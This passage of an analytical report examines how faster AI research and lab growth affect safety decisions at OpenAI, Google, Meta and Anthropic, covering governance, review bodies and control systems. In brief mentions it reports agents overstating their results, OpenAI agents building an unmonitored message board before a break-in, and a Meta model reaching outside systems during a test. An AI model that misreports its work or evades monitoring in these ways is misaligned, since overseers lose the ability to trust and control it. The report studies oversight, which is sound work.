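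In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness. They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

Anthropic's best example of fast research is from April, when it gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the results of weak supervision and those of training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power.

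Differences between the tasks could explain the results. Anthropic compared its agents with two people's work over a week, whereas Epoch compared its models with a method that had already proved successful, a much harder standard that many human researchers would also fail to meet. People also chose the problem and scoring method for Anthropic's experiment, which may have removed much of the difficulty that caused the agents to fail in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

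Epoch's results don't contradict METR's estimate, because METR measured what people and models achieved together. A model that cannot invent a good method can still help someone who has one to test it in an afternoon. The results are a stronger objection to the idea that research will soon speed up without limit. Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation from METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year, but that requires AI to keep taking over more of the work, including the parts at which the models Epoch tested failed. Those models were publicly available in the summer, and Anthropic's internal ones were better by October. Repeating Epoch's test on the latest internal models, with a human method too new to be in their training data, would do more to settle the question than another survey of staff.

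### Less time for safety decisions

When research speeds up, a safety check that takes the same number of days covers less of the lab's work. METR's review of the August risk report covered models as of 15 July and came out 113 days later. If research were moving at twice its old pace, Anthropic's newest models would have advanced as much in those 113 days as they once did in more than seven months. Forecasts also go out of date sooner. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was meant to hold for the next six months of development at OpenAI, but if the pace of progress there doubled, a similar forecast would hold for only about three months.

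A lab can respond to faster research by checking more often, but people still have to read the results and decide what to do. If progress doubled in speed, Anthropic would need a Risk Report every six to twelve weeks, instead of every three to six months, to keep the same amount of progress between reports. It could have Claude do much of the drafting, but it would then be relying on a model to describe the risks of that model's successors.

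Safety research can speed up too. In the supervision experiment, the agents far outperformed the human researchers, at a cost of about $22 an hour. But their method did not work as cleanly on the large models that Anthropic sells, and much safety research has no score for an agent to improve. It is harder to measure whether training has made a model honest than whether the model writes faster code, and an agent that overstates its own results, as Epoch's did, is a poor judge of honesty. Capability research therefore probably gains more from today's models than safety research does, though nobody has measured the difference.

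Even if capability and safety research sped up equally, there would be less room for mistakes. Suppose a lab's capabilities advance by 10 points a month and its safety knowledge by 8, so safety falls behind by 2 points a month. If both rates double, safety falls behind by 4 points a month. If the lab stopped capability research after a year, its safety researchers would need three months to catch up at either speed. But at the faster speed, the gap would be twice as large when the lab stopped, and auditors, courts and lawmakers would have had no more time to notice it.

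Faster research also makes it more tempting to cheat on a joint slowdown. A lab that hides its progress for a month gains twice the head start it used to, and secret progress makes pacing fail in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Its own redactions illustrate why verification is difficult, since the records that would best show a rival how fast Anthropic is moving are also most likely to help that rival catch up.

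## How OpenAI's growth changed its decisions

A lab that does research faster has more decisions to make, and as it grows, more people may have a say in each one. Much of the public evidence about this concerns OpenAI, which grew from a few hundred employees in 2022 to about 4,500 in 2026.

### Staff numbers and review bodies

OpenAI had a few hundred employees when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later it had roughly 750 (Fortune, 2023). Calvin French-Owen, who joined as an engineer in May 2024, recalls in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the company had a little over 1,000 people when he started and over 3,000 a year later. In November 2025, Palazzolo and Muppidi still gave the headcount as "more than 3,000" in *OpenAI*, an organisation chart published by The Information. In March 2026, Fortune relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned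 to have about 8,000. Palazzolo put the number at roughly 4,500 in July.

These counts are rough. The 350 OpenAI employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July 2026 made up 3.3% of its staff on LinkedIn, which implies about 10,600 profiles. Those profiles can include contractors and people who have left, so the actual headcount is probably closer to 4,500.

| Date | Employees | Safety body or rule added around then |
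|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | A few hundred | Deployment Safety Board, shared with Microsoft |
| November 2023 | About 750 | Safety Advisory Group (December) |
| May 2024 | Just over 1,000 | Safety and Security Committee |
| Mid-2025 | Over 3,000 | Rewritten Preparedness Framework (April) |
| November 2025 | More than 3,000 | Directors' duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions (October) |
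| March 2026 | About 4,500 | Frontier Governance Framework (May) |
| July 2026 | About 4,500 | Guidelines for safety cases, outside assessors, reviews at each stage (by November) |

AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates the Safety Advisory Group to 18 December 2023, a month after OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman. OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after the head of a safety team resigned in protest. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the committee's first task was to evaluate the company's safety practices over 90 days. Its members included the chief scientist and the head of security, so some members were reviewing their own work. Altman also sat on it until September 2024, when it became an independent committee of the board.

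OpenAI therefore seems to have added safety bodies in response to crises more than to growth in headcount, though it announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, before the attempt to remove Altman. Governments caused some of the later changes. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the directors' duty was one of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before they let OpenAI restructure. OpenAI (2026) presented the Frontier Governance Framework as showing how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

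### Codex in seven weeks

French-Owen, who had co-founded a software company before joining OpenAI, found that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly", from reporting lines to hiring. When he first asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though OpenAI had started quarterly planning by the time he left. Small groups began projects without asking permission, and teams formed around the promising ones.

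This led to a lot of duplicated work. OpenAI had three or four prototypes of Codex, its coding agent, before it decided to launch one. Duplication can be useful at that stage. If each of four prototypes has an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Duplication is harder to justify in code that everyone relies on. French-Owen came across about half a dozen libraries, or reusable pieces of code, for jobs such as managing queues and running agents. Someone had to maintain each library, and a safety feature added to one would not have protected the others.

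The Codex team took seven weeks from the first lines of code to a public launch. It had about 17 people: eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in sales and marketing, and a product manager. When it needed more engineers to meet its launch date, ChatGPT's managers lent it two the next day. French-Owen worked until 11 or midnight most nights.

The seven weeks spent building Codex don't include some earlier work. In November 2024, about six months before Codex came out, OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent, and its staff were using internal prototypes by February. The team also relied on infrastructure and training methods that other groups had built. These shared systems caused some of the remaining delays. Automated tests could take half an hour, and the night before the launch, five people stayed up until 4 a.m. to update the company's main server program.

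French-Owen, who worked on products, called his view of OpenAI "my little window". He doesn't describe how leaders settled a disputed launch or whether the Safety Advisory Group ever overruled a team. His account of the Codex sprint doesn't mention a safety review, but other staff could have done one without him. Secrecy also limited what employees knew about each other's work, and he regularly read company news in the press before the company announced it internally. He saw many people working on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech and biological weapons rather than on AI seeking power. He joined in May 2024, so he couldn't compare this with how the company had worked before.

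### Why agreement gets harder with size

When OpenAI grew from 1,000 people to 3,000, the number of possible pairs of people rose about ninefold, from 499,500 to 4,498,500. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, a formula the software engineer Fred Brooks used in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding people to a late project can delay it further.

Most of those people never need to speak to each other. Suppose the company divides its staff into teams of 20:

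| | 1,000 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs of people | 499,500 | 4,498,500 |
| Teams | 50 | 150 |
| Pairs of people on the same team | 9,500 | 28,500 |
| Pairs of teams | 1,225 | 11,175 |

Each employee has 19 close colleagues at either size, so a team that can make its own decisions need not slow down as the company grows. The Codex team was in roughly this position. But the number of pairs of teams also rises about ninefold, so the company saves time only if teams rarely need each other's agreement.

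Some safety rules have to bind every team, because one team that lets a dangerous model out can harm everyone, while a team that makes a bad product decision may lose only its own product. For example, a company might ban models in training from accessing the live internet. If each team has an independent 1% chance of breaking the rule, perhaps because nobody told its newest members, the chance that every team keeps it is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, with 50 teams and 22% with 150. To get back to 61% with 150 teams, the company would have to cut each team's chance of a breach to about a third of 1%.

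The same numbers apply if any team can veto a proposed rule and each has a 1% chance of objecting. A company can avoid the vetoes by letting one group decide, but that group may become a bottleneck. If it can settle 10 cases a week, it will keep up with 50 teams that bring it a total of 8 a week. If 150 teams bring it a total of 24 a week, its backlog will grow by 14 cases a week.

The number of jobs a safety team must watch can grow much faster than an AI lab's staff, because a few researchers can now start an enormous amount of work. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. To explain why research needs strict controls, OpenAI cited this example and the large number of actions by models in training that no person checks individually.

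### What research on fast decisions found

Companies can make decisions both quickly and carefully. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Kathleen Eisenhardt, 1989) studied eight makers of small computers. The fastest settled major questions within about four months, while the slowest took a year or more. The fast firms used more information than the slow ones, particularly up-to-date figures on their own operations, and compared several options at once. When their managers could not agree, the chief executive and the manager most concerned decided after hearing the others. The fast firms also tended to perform better, though the sample was small.

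Baum and Wally tested the link between speed and performance on a larger scale in *Strategic Decision Speed and Firm Performance* (2003), using data from 318 chief executives. Firms that made strategic decisions quickly later grew more and earned higher profits. Firms decided faster when top managers kept control of strategy but left daily operations to others, and when the firm had formal routines for ordinary matters.

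Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning closely observed an internet start-up and described the opposite danger in *The Speed Trap* (2002). Fast decisions helped the company grow at first, but growth brought commitments that seemed to require still faster decisions. Its managers came to see speed as a necessity, and their haste contributed to the company's failure.

Eisenhardt's finding about options applies fairly directly to an AI lab. In April 2024, before OpenAI's rushed tests of GPT-4o, company leaders agreed that if the results were alarming, they would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested, an OpenAI representative said in an account published by the Sun Journal. With this fallback, a bad result would not have forced them to choose between cancelling the launch and releasing a dangerous model. But the plan also preserved the launch date, so it did little to give the testers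 more time.

Baum and Wally's pattern also fits a lab that lets product teams work freely but has one body set the safety rules. However, they measured success by growth and profit. A lab could do well on both for years while running a small risk of catastrophe, especially one that would mostly harm other people. A computer maker also finds out fairly soon whether a product sells, but a lab that skips a safety check usually suffers no consequences, so its managers may wrongly conclude that the check was unnecessary.

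OpenAI shows some signs of a speed trap. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) linked the company's hiring plan to a push for business customers, whom it had been losing to Anthropic. More staff raise costs, so the company needs more sales, which can make the next launch more urgent. But salaries are a small part of these costs according to French-Owen, who considered nearly every cost negligible next to that of chips. OpenAI also paused training twice in 2026, which would have been very hard for a company fully caught in such a trap.

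### Safety decisions from 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Microsoft let people in India use GPT-4 through its Bing search engine before the joint safety board had approved it. According to Madhyamam Online's summary of a New Yorker investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test, and OpenAI's "leadership" did not hear of the test at the time.

Other accounts focus on what Altman told the company's directors. Windows Central relays a Wall Street Journal report that Altman attended a board meeting without mentioning the test, and that one director learned of it from an employee afterwards. This implies that Altman already knew about the test. The accounts are compatible if "leadership" meant the board, or if Altman found out between the test and the meeting. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, describes a second problem involving the same safety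 board. Altman told the directors that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but one of them, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one enhancement.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in 2026 that the model used in India did not pose a huge risk, but she objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" (quoted in *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*). This is a good point, because a company that skips a review when the stakes are low will find it easier to skip the next. Under cross-examination, she also gave her "speculative opinion" that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

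The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to Silicon UK, Toner later said that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, was reportedly worried that Altman was bringing products to market too quickly, but soon changed sides. Within days of the dismissal, more than 700 of the roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman.

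The letter is an exception to the idea that decisions slow down as the number of pairs of people grows. Hundreds of people agreed on a drastic step over a weekend because each only had to decide whether to sign a text that someone else had written. Size slows a decision much more when people have to work out the terms together. By acting so quickly, the employees also made it almost impossible for the directors to use their main power, replacing the chief executive. Many employees also had a financial stake in the company, so the letter does not show that they had considered and rejected the board's safety concerns.

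In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as joint head of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Fortune (2024) reports that he had concluded that managers did not intend to give his team the resources they had promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

Even if OpenAI had kept its original promise, the promise would have lost some of its value as the company grew. In July 2023 OpenAI offered the team 20% of the computing power it had secured *by then*, to be used over four years. If OpenAI's total computing power later tripled, that amount would be less than 7% of the total. A promise of 20% of whatever the company had each year would have grown with the company, but it would also have cost much more.

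### Growth, competition, leadership or money

OpenAI's growth explains little about the India test. The company was still small, and the test was run by Microsoft, a partner with its own commercial interests. The Deployment Safety Board had no effective way to stop Microsoft, and having more or fewer staff would not have changed that.

The directors complained mostly about leadership. Altman could have told them about ChatGPT in one email, whatever the company's size. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, and Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Piedmont Exedra reported that the former director Tasha McCauley described growing doubts about whether the non-profit board was really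 overseeing the company's for-profit arm.

These witnesses testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who owns a rival lab, and some had fallen out with Altman. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether the complaints about safety reviews were fair.

Leike's resignation is harder to attribute to one cause. A small lab with fixed resources might also have refused his team the chips. By 2024, though, the many employees and customers that ChatGPT had brought to OpenAI needed them too, and the company had to keep up with Google and Anthropic. NeuronFeed quotes Campbell's testimony that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021 but became "more like a product-focused organization". Hiring for products could have caused that shift, or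 Altman could have decided to put products first, which then led to the hiring.

Competition also affects OpenAI's decisions by making the company grow, so the effects of competition and growth are hard to separate. OpenAI planned to hire thousands of people partly because it was losing customers to Anthropic. If those people make it harder to apply a safety rule throughout the company, competition has weakened the rule even if no manager ever cut a test short to beat a rival.

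Comparing similar decisions at different sizes would help show how growth affected them. The Codex launch suggests that OpenAI could still release a product quickly with nearly 3,000 employees. There is better evidence that growth affected work across teams, such as the duplicated libraries and the unreliable shared code. The unmonitored message board that OpenAI's agents used before the Hugging Face break-in may be another example. The agents had built it inside a shared service for managing software components, which many people relied on but few may have watched closely. But a much smaller lab with thousands of agents could have missed it too.

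### The system OpenAI had by November 2026

OpenAI's recent changes leave people less to agree on during an emergency. One is the written safety case for a training run, whose assumptions staff can argue about before the run begins instead of after something has gone wrong. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

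The second is the safety review before each wider use of a model, where reviewers have to look for different things each time. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model to behave well, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Before staff can use the model in their normal work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get round restrictions, partly by replaying records of employees' Codex use. After public release, the company also investigates suspicious accounts.

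These reviews could become the kind of bottleneck described above, particularly if OpenAI nearly doubles its staff. The company could add reviewers, but they would have to agree on a common standard. It could also approve low-risk models quickly, as long as someone other than a model's builders judged its risk.

The third change is Control Room, the central system behind OpenAI's 35-second halt. It covers every job that runs a model on the company's research computers, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The halt takes effect in the shared system that runs the models, so it does not depend on each researcher writing a stop function. Otherwise, because of the duplicated code, OpenAI would have had to add a working halt to each of its half a dozen libraries for running agents and to every new one that a team wrote.

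The 35-second delay occurs because the system stores each job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, model output stops as well. That is the safer choice, but one fault could interrupt research across the whole company.

OpenAI has decided in advance to stop a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. The system calls the security staff and stops the job automatically, whereas in September OpenAI waited for people to order a halt. This works because the rule is simple and a false alarm wastes only some training time. A similar rule for a model that might be deceiving its testers would be harder to write, because people can disagree about what the evidence means.

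An automatic halt also depends on someone having known what to look for. OpenAI opened a security response on July 5, a day after the service containing the agents' message board broke down, but did not discover the attack on Hugging Face until July 20. To help with this, OpenAI now lets any of its thousands of employees propose an incident for public disclosure without everyone having to agree, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreements.

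The outside assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, who began work in November, could check how well these arrangements work as the company grows. OpenAI has set the rules for their access, disputes and publication. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. To measure decision time, the assessors would need to see when someone first raised a concern and when a person with authority settled it. French-Owen's account suggests that employees see only part of that record, so even an ordinary employee's access might not be enough.

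## How Google, Meta and Anthropic organised for speed

OpenAI added review bodies as it grew, while three of its rivals changed who had to agree on a decision. Google merged two research groups, Meta cut hundreds of jobs, and Anthropic hired thousands of people but left control with its founders and an independent trust.

### Google merges its research groups

Before April 2023, Google had two leading AI research groups. Google Brain, part of the company's research division, had developed the transformer. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, was best known for AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players. Each group trained its own large language models, so their engineers were solving similar problems and competing for the same chips.

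On 20 April 2023, less than five months after the launch of ChatGPT had set off Google's code red, the company merged Brain and DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*, described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, headed the new unit. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that they had to work faster and "simplify the way we make decisions".

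The merger divided responsibility for Google's models between two people. Pichai and Hassabis explained in *Google DeepMind* that Hassabis would lead the development of the most capable systems, while Jeff Dean would become Google's chief scientist, report directly to Pichai and head the most important technical projects. The first of these projects was a series of models that could handle images as well as text, which became Gemini. Google also created a Scientific Board, led by Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind, to oversee the unit's research.

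Some duplication remained because Google Research still had teams that built models. Pichai moved them into Google DeepMind in April 2024, as he announced in *Building for our AI future*. He wanted to bring the most compute-intensive work together in one place and give product teams that needed a model a single point of contact.

He reorganised safety work at the same time. The Responsible AI teams in Google Research moved to Google DeepMind to be closer to the people building models, and other responsibility teams joined the company's central Trust and Safety group. Google also began to standardise launch requirements for AI features. Safety staff who work beside the builders can find problems while they are still easy to fix, but they answer to managers who also want the model finished. Trust and Safety was outside Google DeepMind and so was further removed from that pressure, though it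 still answered to the same chief executive.

Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger. Pichai credited the merger with speeding them up, but he had ordered it and so had reason to favour it. Google had also been moving staff to AI since the code red. Google took the lead only with Gemini 3 in November 2025, 31 months after the merger, and soon lost it. Deccan Chronicle's *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reports that Sergey Brin addressed hundreds of employees in April 2026 and urged Google DeepMind to move faster. Google had meant to launch Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but it was still unreleased in August.

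Google then reorganised again. On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over daily management and become chair of the unit. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools. Putting the model and its main app under one manager removes a negotiation before each launch. Kavukcuoglu is also now the person best placed to delay a model for safety reasons, but Pichai will hold him responsible if it is late.

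Google was losing senior researchers too. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean left to start a company with three other well-known Google researchers. Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Dean said that outside a public company his team could make choices that were not in its purest financial interests.

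The August changes probably had little effect on the arrival of Gemini 4 in October, since Hassabis had already praised the model's progress in his note to staff. The merger's effect is also hard to isolate, because Google led, fell behind and missed a launch date under the same basic structure.

### Meta tries a smaller team

In 2025 Meta's Llama 4 fell well short of its rivals. That summer Meta gathered its AI work into a division called Superintelligence Labs and hired Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to run it. In October Wang cut about 600 jobs. He argued in a memo, which Axios reported, that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and that each person would have more responsibility.

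The cuts left the division with just under 3,000 people, about a sixth fewer than before. The formula for pairs of people gives a 31% fall in the number of possible conversations. But cutting staff speeds up a decision only if fewer people have to agree. Suppose a launch needs approval from five teams in turn, and each takes two days. If every team loses a sixth of its staff and the workload stays the same, each approval takes 2.4 days, and the launch waits 12 days instead of 10. If Meta abolishes one of the five teams instead, the wait falls to eight days because nobody does that team's check any more.

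Wang cut jobs in Meta's long-established research group and in product and infrastructure teams. He spared TBD Lab, a small group building the next large model, which included many of Meta's expensive new recruits and continued to hire.

Muse Spark, the first model of the new line, came out about six months after the cuts and brought Meta close to the leaders. It is hard to credit the cuts for this, because the group that mattered most for the model had grown and Meta had also spent heavily on chips and salaries. The cuts could have helped by freeing chips or by ending arguments over which model to build, but to show that, Meta would have to publish how long similar decisions took before and after October.

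Meta was speeding up its risk reviews over the same period. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of the privacy and user safety checks that staff had done before a product changed. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant answer. Meta said people would still judge new and complicated cases. In the same week as the AI cuts, it cut jobs in the group that did these reviews.

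This is the clearest case of Meta shortening decision time by removing people from a safety process. But it concerned changes to products such as Instagram, and most of these reviewers were not testing whether a new model could help build a weapon. The cuts are therefore weak evidence about how carefully Meta tested Muse Spark. They do show which reviews Meta considered routine. A team that fills in its own questionnaire may not recognise that its case is new.

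### Anthropic grows more than fivefold

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to prospectus figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The 2026 figure is higher than OpenAI's last reported headcount. As a rough check, the percentages in the July petition imply about 5,600 LinkedIn profiles.

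If Anthropic grew at a steady rate, it would have doubled in size about every eight months. At least half of its staff in September 2026 would then have joined since January, and at most 18% could have been there at the end of 2024. A company growing this fast can't rely on colleagues having worked through earlier disputes together.

Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than its staff. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) put revenue per employee at $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier and close to Nvidia's $7.2 million. Each employee's decisions therefore affect far more business, and probably far more customers, than before.

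Anthropic has tried to hold this workforce together with a shared mission, and seems to have partly succeeded. In July, the share of its staff who signed the petition was about three times OpenAI's. Staff also disagree with the company in public, as they did in reaction to a resignation in September. But a common culture does not necessarily make a company more cautious, because people who join out of worry about AI may also be the ones who most want to build it before someone else does.

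Anthropic's product teams save time by letting Claude write most of the code and by releasing features early. In January 2026 the company launched Cowork, an agent for office work. Staff said they built it in about a week and a half, compared with seven weeks for OpenAI's Codex. Like the Codex team, they had a head start, because Cowork used the same agent as Anthropic's existing programming tool. Anthropic released it as a "research preview", at first only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. A preview lets a team learn from customers before the feature is finished, and withdraw it if it goes wrong.

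This method also carries a risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that it could lose visibility into its own operations as it relies more on Claude for work such as software engineering. If a misaligned model introduced a flaw, the staff responsible for the code might never have read it.

### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Most Risk Reports need approval only from the chief executive and one designated officer, so the company's own managers are the ones who can stop a new model quickly.

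Above them is a seven-seat board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four of the directors through its single share of Class T stock, which gives it no claim on profits. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. Since Anthropic went public in November, the seven co-founders have controlled that vote through a company that holds the only share of Class F stock. This share carries 50.1% of the general vote, and all the ordinary shares together carry 49.9% (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders can therefore choose three directors even if every other shareholder objects, but they cannot use the share to choose the trust's four.

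Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon 14.6%, but Zinner notes that both hold stock with no general vote. Google therefore can't vote to speed up or delay the models of Anthropic, its rival, and neither can Amazon, although both companies have influence as suppliers.

The founders' control has limits. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that if most founders cannot agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a sudden takeover of the board harder.

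The trust's majority is not absolute either, because the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which lets them vote on a few specified matters. Many of them would own shares whose value might depend on a disputed launch. At OpenAI in 2023, staff with a similar interest helped defeat the board after it dismissed the chief executive.

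| Who | Relevant power | How soon it could affect a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and designated officer | Approve most Risk Reports or order a delay | The same day |
| Board of directors | Instruct or replace the chief executive | Probably days, once directors know of a problem |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove four directors, and approve some Risk Reports | Immediately if the launch needs its approval, otherwise days or weeks |
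| Founders' Class F share | Decide most general shareholder votes | Probably weeks, because shareholders must first hold a vote |

The last column is an estimate because neither the trust nor the founders' share has publicly stopped a launch. The founders can act much faster than their share suggests because Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela is president. Their voting power mainly protects them from being replaced after an unpopular delay or launch.

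The trust has a direct veto only over Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal-risk analysis. Otherwise the trustees have to persuade managers, or replace directors with ones who will overrule the managers. Replacing directors would be a drastic way to delay a launch by two weeks. The trustees also have to hear about the problem in time. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the user loops (2026) found that Anthropic's charter required advance notice to the trust of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The examples did not include an ordinary product launch.

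For part of 2026, the trust lacked a working majority on the board. One of its directors resigned in May, and loops found the seat still vacant on 7 October. The vacancy left three trust-elected directors on a board of six, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie. The trust's directors therefore could not have outvoted the other three when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June. The trust lacked a majority because it delayed filling the seat, which it had the power to do.

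Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic describes them as financially disinterested. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other three trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. They are used to weighty decisions, but none of the four made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A fifth trustee left in August to become an Anthropic executive, which makes the trust less clearly separate from the managers it oversees.

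The board also has its own safety and risk committee. In October KSL reported that its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A committee of two people with other careers can question managers about their procedures, but it is unlikely to examine test results in the last days before a launch.

### What departing researchers said

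On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the AI industry. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The Pioneer's *AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". He said they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves.

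Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also said the risk from current models was low. He was speaking for himself, and Anthropic itself had not responded by 9 September.

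Coxon and Anthropic largely agree about the company's motive, since its leaders also argue that a careful lab should stay near the front. They disagree about whether that justifies the risk. Coxon had worked on the models and was not leaving for a competitor, which makes his account more credible. But he had joined Anthropic only that year, and the published accounts of his resignation do not mention a specific launch that went ahead too early or a test the company skipped. They support the view that competition affects how Anthropic's researchers think, but are much weaker evidence about any one release decision.

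Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, had already resigned in February, writing in a letter that "the world is in peril". Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. If so, the founders' votes protect the company from impatient shareholders but not from pressure to keep up with faster rivals.

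### The three companies compared

The sizes below are not strictly comparable. Google's figure comes from the July petition, whose percentages imply about 10,500 LinkedIn profiles, probably for its AI unit alone. For OpenAI, the same method gave more than twice the reported headcount.

| | Google | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | At most about 10,500 in the AI unit | Just under 3,000 in the AI division after the 2025 cuts | About 5,300 in the whole company |
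| Unit that decides on release | Google DeepMind under Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai | Superintelligence Labs under Wang, with Mark Zuckerberg above him | Chief executive and a designated officer, with the board above them |
| Independent check | Trust and Safety is separate from the model builders but inside Google; the White House Accord calls for outside audits | The accord calls for outside audits; software has replaced many human reviews of product changes | The trust can replace most directors and must approve some Risk Reports; METR has reviewed the company from outside |
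| Known failure | Published Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card 22 days after release | A model reached outside systems during a test | Amazon's researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch |
| Quality of the evidence | Good on structure, from leaders' memos; poor on whether it made decisions faster | Mostly a leaked memo and press reports; poor on safety testing | Good on staff numbers and voting rights, from a legal filing; poor on how managers settle a disputed launch |
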